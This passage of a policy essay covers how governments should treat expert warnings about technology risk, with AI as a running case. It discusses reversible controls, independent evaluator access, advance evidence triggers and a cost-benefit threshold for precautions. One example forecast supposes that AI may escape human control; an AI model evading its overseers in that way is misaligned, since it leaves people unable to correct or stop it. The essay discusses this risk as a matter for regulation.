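AI does not fit that pattern well. Parson lists it among the "weakly defined" technologies, for which one name covers so many activities that a rule can easily restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. Critics of the proposed ban on superintelligence, for example, complain that it would outlaw existing systems. A few large developers could still adopt layers of protection like those at a nuclear plant, but people who run downloaded models at home would be much harder to supervise.

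Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. Parson goes further and argues that for very serious risks, governments should impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need, and design them so that officials can tighten or loosen them as evidence arrives. The NIH did roughly this with recombinant DNA. Parson acknowledges that this approach gives technical agencies more power at the expense of elected legislators. Agencies can also be slow to loosen a rule that has become unnecessary.

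### Rules for using an expert warning

Officials who receive an expert warning should ask what each part of it is based on. For example, a forecast might say that AI will soon complete month-long tasks and then escape human control. The first part extrapolates a trend, and the second is a judgement. Officials can check the extrapolation by looking at how long the trend has lasted and how much errors in the data would affect the result. To assess the judgement, they need the expert's reasons and track record.

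Recombinant DNA shows the limits of this rule. The warning rested entirely on judgement, but a short pause was still sensible because the possible harm was severe and little was lost by waiting. Officials who know what kind of calculation is behind a warning know where to look for mistakes, but they also have to consider what is at stake when deciding how much to spend on a precaution.

Officials should also commission independent checks, like the American review of the bomb in 1941, but several reviewers can share one mistake. Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Reviewers who all relied on those findings would have agreed on the wrong limit. At least one team should therefore take its own measurements or start from different assumptions. For AI, that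 means giving evaluators enough access to run their own tests, because a company's summary of its results reflects the company's assumptions.

Governments and companies should decide in advance which evidence will trigger which action. Otherwise they can keep asking for more evidence whenever acting would be inconvenient. DuPont made a loose commitment of this kind when it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous. But the promise specified no measurement and left the company to judge the evidence, and DuPont was still making CFCs more than a decade later.

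A precise trigger can fail too. One based on average global ozone might not have gone off in 1985, because the dramatic loss was over Antarctica. AI tests have a similar weakness, because models soon outgrow them. A proposal by Wasil and colleagues, which Hatz classes as domestic regulation, would address part of this problem. It borrows a rule from nuclear regulation that the developer must show that a risk is below a set limit. If the test no longer works, the developer has not shown this and can't proceed. But the rule would also delay safe systems whose developers had no good way to prove their safety.

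Finally, officials should start with precautions that are useful even if the warning is wrong. Suppose that a precaution costs C, brings a benefit B only if the warning is right, and brings a smaller benefit S in any case. If p is the probability that the warning is right, the precaution is worthwhile when

pB + S > C, or p > (C − S) / B

Suppose better security at an AI company costs $50 million and would prevent a $5 billion disaster if the warning is right. If the security has no other benefit, it is worthwhile when the warning has more than a 1 percent chance of being right. If it also prevents $40 million of ordinary theft, that threshold falls to 0.2 percent. If the ordinary savings exceed the cost, the security is worthwhile even if the warning is wrong, so nobody needs to agree on the warning's probability. This is helpful when experts' estimates differ as widely as they do for AI.

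These precautions may be too small for the danger. Insulating houses saves money whether or not the climate warms, but it won't stop global warming. Replacing the internet's encryption has few benefits if nobody ever builds a large quantum computer, yet the possible loss justifies the cost. The rule therefore helps decide what to do first, but a serious warning may still warrant expensive precautions.

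A step that looks useful in every case can also turn out to be harmful. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety sometimes increases the risk, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. If AI companies behave like the competitors in that model, safety research will reduce the danger only if a law or an agreement also stops them from releasing systems earlier.
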